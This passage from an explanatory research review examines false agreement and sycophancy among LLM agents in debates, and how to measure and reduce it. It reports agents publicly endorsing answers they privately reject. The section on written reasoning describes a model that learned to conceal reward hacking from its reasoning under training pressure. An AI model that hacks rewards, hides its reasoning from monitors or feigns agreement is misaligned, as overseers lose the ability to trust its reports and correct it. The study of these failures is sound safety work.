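Suppose that, at some point in a discussion, an agent has a probability *p* of endorsing A in public and *h* of endorsing it in a hidden answer. After a public endorsement of A, a repeated public answer will differ with probability 1 − *p* and a hidden answer with probability 1 − *h*, a difference of *p* − *h*. The 10% is the average of *p* − *h* over the 200 endorsements, so it doesn't show which 20 of the 50 agents were complying. It will also understate the audience's influence if some agents endorse A more readily in public and others more readily in private.

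The subtraction assumes that the sentence about readers affects the answer only by changing the audience. Any new sentence might change a close decision, and the re-asking control can't detect this because it changes no words. The problem is worst at temperature 0, where an identical prompt usually gets the same answer, so nearly every difference would count as an effect of the audience. A second control could add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the public prompt, such as one about the file format the program uses to store replies.

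Small samples are another problem. If the 200 cases were independent, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2% to 18%. The range is probably wider because agents in the same discussion read mostly the same text.

The ballots help to interpret differences between the public and hidden answers. An agent that chose B on its ballot, endorsed A in public and chose B in its hidden answer seems to have gone along with the group despite preferring B, as the members of Harvey's family did. If it chose A on its ballot but B in its hidden answer, something in the discussion may have persuaded it without its saying so. The ratings show whether the agent thought A was much worse than B or only slightly worse.

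### Private support and the group's forecast

The estimates in step 5 show whether agents misjudge one another. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a voting rule that uses such estimates. Everyone answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one whose actual share of the votes most exceeds its predicted share.

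For example, suppose a crowd votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 60% answer yes and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40% know the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to answer yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 86% for yes and 14% for no. "No" gets 40% of the votes, far more than predicted, so the rule picks it even though most people voted yes.

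Suppose nine of the ten agents publicly endorse A, four endorse it in their hidden answers, and the ten agents' average forecast is that eight would endorse it in private. Private support is then 40 percentage points below the forecast and 50 points below public support. If the average forecast had been four, the public-private gap would still be 50 points, but the agents, like the dictator's advisers, would know that support for A was weak.

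The program should also ask each agent, before the discussion, to forecast how many agents privately support the answer. If the average forecast rises from four to eight while private support stays at four, the discussion has misled the agents about one another's private views.

The voting rule would go further and choose B, because 60% of the agents privately prefer it and only 20% were expected to. This requires the additional assumption that the people who know the right answer also know that others will get it wrong. Copies of one model with the same prompt contain no such informed minority, and they may all make much the same forecast whichever answer they give. If every copy predicts 80% support for A and 70% choose it, the rule picks B only because the model overestimated its own consistency. Copies that hold different evidence, like the members of the hiring panels, are more like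 a human crowd.

In most trials with language models, the rule has done no better than counting votes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on yes-or-no questions, both with repeated samples from one model and with 125 votes pooled from five models. No voting method, including this one, consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, while on other sets it was right about half the time. The samples also varied little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

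They also showed models a string of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Agents can therefore agree without shared knowledge or any conversation. Uncertain models were better at predicting other models' answers than at finding the correct answer, so these predictions are more useful for studying misperception than for choosing an answer.

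In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a mathematical reason for the rule to fail. They estimate each answer's expected support from how often each model's answers match the others' over many questions, rather than asking models for forecasts. Suppose two agents are always right and two guess at random between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. But the right answer's expected support was 2.33 votes, because the two reliable agents always agree. It therefore gets fewer votes than expected, and the rule picks the wrong answer. In this example, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote with random tie-breaking. Ai and colleagues also prove that a majority vote is the best possible rule for equally accurate agents whose errors are independent, although copies of a model often share errors.

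Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, the trial closest to a review panel, had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. However, they better indicated how likely the panel was to be right, and the related rules cut the average error in the panel's stated confidence by 21% to 32%.

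These trials all tested whether forecasts help find the right answer, not whether they reveal that agents in a discussion have misjudged one another. Detecting such misjudgments requires only honest hidden answers and forecasts. A large gap between the two is a reason to review the decision, but it doesn't mean the less popular proposal is better.

### What agents write before they answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a debate program can hide that text from the other agents. The reasoning comes from the same call as the public statement, so it avoids the problems of timing and wording that affect hidden answers. If an agent writes in its reasoning that B is better but that it will support A to avoid conflict, its compliance can be identified without a second call. However, a person or another model has to read the reasoning.

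An agent might not write such a thing down, though, and training can make it less likely to do so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening with *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures, which come from a small training run separate from any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

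If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46 by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions.

The run involved shortcuts rather than agreement between agents, but a developer who penalised agents for writing "I'll just go along with them" could easily get the same result, with agents still going along but no longer writing about it. Even after the training, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts, so written reasoning can still reveal a good deal, though it is more useful for confirming false agreement than for ruling it out.

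Some models may also be able to keep a thought out of their written reasoning when they have a reason to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. In the study by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, the same model's public and confidential decisions differed the most. Nobody has shown that it used this control to hide the difference. A simple check would be to take the agents whose confidential answers contradict their public statements and count how many mention the contradiction in their reasoning.

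### Less false agreement, or less agreement of every kind?

Telling agents to object to everything is an easy way to make them agree less. The six-step test can show whether an intervention also makes their agreement more honest. Suppose an intervention cuts the number of public endorsements from 200 to 120, and the number due to the audience from 20 to 12. False agreement still makes up 10% of endorsements, so the agents agree less but no more honestly. If 182 endorsements remained and only 2 were due to the audience, the intervention would have removed most of the false agreement without reducing the number of other endorsements.

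The published trials of the interventions below measured accuracy or changes in agents' answers, but did not compare agents' public statements with private answers given at the same time. The trials can therefore show whether a group performs better, but they are only weak evidence of whether its members are more candid.

**Voting and consensus.** *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for three agents to reach a decision, keeping the rest of the debate the same. Under the three consensus rules, agents worked towards a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then, depending on the rule, voted for one answer, ranked the answers, approved as many as they liked, or divided 25 points among them.

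The table shows average scores for agents running on Llama 3 8B. The voting column leaves out approval voting, and the reading scores measure overlap with the correct text.

| Questions | One agent reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist knowledge (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
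| Reading (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. Voting beats consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the murder mysteries and the reading questions.

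Consensus took an average of 1.42 rounds and voting took 3.38. With three agents, that is about four messages for consensus and ten for voting, plus the votes. Some of the difference arises because agents couldn't vote until they had finished three rounds. Consensus also takes fewer rounds partly because agents agree so readily, which is a doubtful benefit if the agreement is false.

In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer, which tied the vote. A review panel that asks only whether each proposal is acceptable could have the same problem. Its agents might approve both A and B even if they all prefer B. Asking them to rank the proposals or divide points between them would reveal that preference without extra model calls. A secret ballot might reveal more, but the experiments compared voting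 rules without varying who could see the votes.

**Independent drafts.** In the standard debates, the first agent proposed an answer and the others mostly improved on it. Kaesberg and colleagues tried several ways to get more varied answers to the multi-step questions.

| Change to the debate | Similarity of final answers | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 0 |
| Everyone drafts an answer first | 0.870 | +3.3 |
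| Everyone drafts first, then sees only the others' previous solutions | 0.845 | +7.4 |
| Agents have instructions to be critical | 0.843 | +1.1 |
| Agents share reasoning but not answers | 0.916 | −6.4 |

Telling agents to be critical made their answers as varied as limiting communication did, but improved accuracy much less, so reducing agreement is not enough by itself. Independent drafting lets each agent form a view before it sees the others' answers, though the agent can still drop that view later. It needs few or no extra calls because the agents have to write something in the first round anyway.

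Another of their experiments also suggests that more objections don't necessarily help. Agents saw the group's final answer and could accept or challenge it. Also showing them the discussion cut the rate of challenges by 60% on the multi-step questions. But the challenges did not improve the answers on any of the four question sets, and they made about 3% of the answers to the reasoning questions worse.

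In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) tried to reduce sycophancy by refining agents' prompts during the debate, based on how the agents interacted. Across six sets of reasoning questions and three models, the method was more accurate than single agents and other kinds of debate. They also argue that sycophancy wastes model calls, because agents that echo one another instead of engaging with the arguments need more rounds to settle on an answer.

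Higher accuracy suggests that the method didn't just suppress agreement, since agents that didn't learn from one another would also miss corrections. But the agents could have become more accurate by reasoning better, without becoming more candid. The method saves calls only if the rounds it avoids would have used more calls than its rewrites do. If each rewrite took one call, a three-agent debate would have to end one round sooner for every three rewrites just to use the same number of calls.

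**Warning agents about their peers.** In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told agents how sycophantic their peers were. Six Llama and Qwen models of different sizes discussed whether to agree with a user who claimed that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question was right. The experimenters had first measured how often each model endorsed such claims, including how often it did so after choosing a different answer when asked neutrally. During the discussion, each agent saw its peers' latest answers and a label for each peer, ranging from least to very sycophantic.

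The labels raised the accuracy of the majority's final answer by up to 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama model gained the most, at 22 points. Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. In a poster on the same study for SIGDIAL 2026, a conference on dialogue systems, Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14% on 15 further subjects.

However, the user was wrong every time. An agent that rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 100%, but only 50% if the user had been right half the time. Labels that made agents distrust anyone who sided with the user would therefore have looked equally successful. The real labels did work better than random ones, so the word "sycophantic" in the prompt wasn't responsible for the whole gain. But following the real labels also meant discounting the models most likely to endorse the user's claim, which always helped here.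 Repeating the experiment with users who are sometimes right would show whether the labels reduce only false agreement or all agreement with the user.

The poster says that one of the scores covers questions where an agent "privately disagrees" with the user. The agent gave its private answer before it saw the user's claim, so a lower score could mean less compliance or less conversion. The simplest score takes about 500 calls per model, because the experimenters asked each of 250 practice questions with and without the user's claim. Once the scores are calculated, the labels add a few lines to each prompt but need no extra calls. They would be useless in a group of copies of one model, because every copy would have the same label.

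**Adding dissenters.** In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough to stop many people from going along with the majority. Smaller language models seem to need more than one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave each agent seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer.

| Size of model | No allies | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
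| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The figures, from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), show how often models conformed to the wrong answer. Large models conformed less with each added ally, while the others hardly changed until the allies were close to a majority. Kumarappan and Mujoo saw a much bigger effect when they replaced one of three peers, but they measured it in a model's activations, and one peer in three is a larger share than one in seven.

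Adding a permanent dissenter requires one more model call per round, and the developer usually doesn't know which answer the dissenter should support. If it always opposes the majority, it will draw agents away from right answers as well as wrong ones. Instructing agents to resist their peers has the same weakness.

**Training.** Developers could also change the model itself. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's earlier *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring system that rewards people for surprisingly common answers. The model answers the same question many times while a user presses a view on it, and each time it also predicts how the other attempts will turn out. The main part of an answer's score is

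score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If all ten agents in the example had predicted 80% support for A, each private vote for A would score log(0.4/0.8), or about −0.69, and each private vote for B would score log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

After training with this score, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The gain in accuracy suggests that the model did not just learn to keep its answers regardless of whether they were right. Training did not require known correct answers, but it took considerably more computing than methods that use them. The trained model needs no extra calls.

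The forecasts may not have been necessary. A related score that gives a bonus for rare answers and uses no forecasts also worked, and Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the bonus is what reduces sycophancy. Such a bonus could be risky in a group, where the rare answer is sometimes wrong. They trained the model to resist pressure from a user, and it may still give in to several agents that agree.
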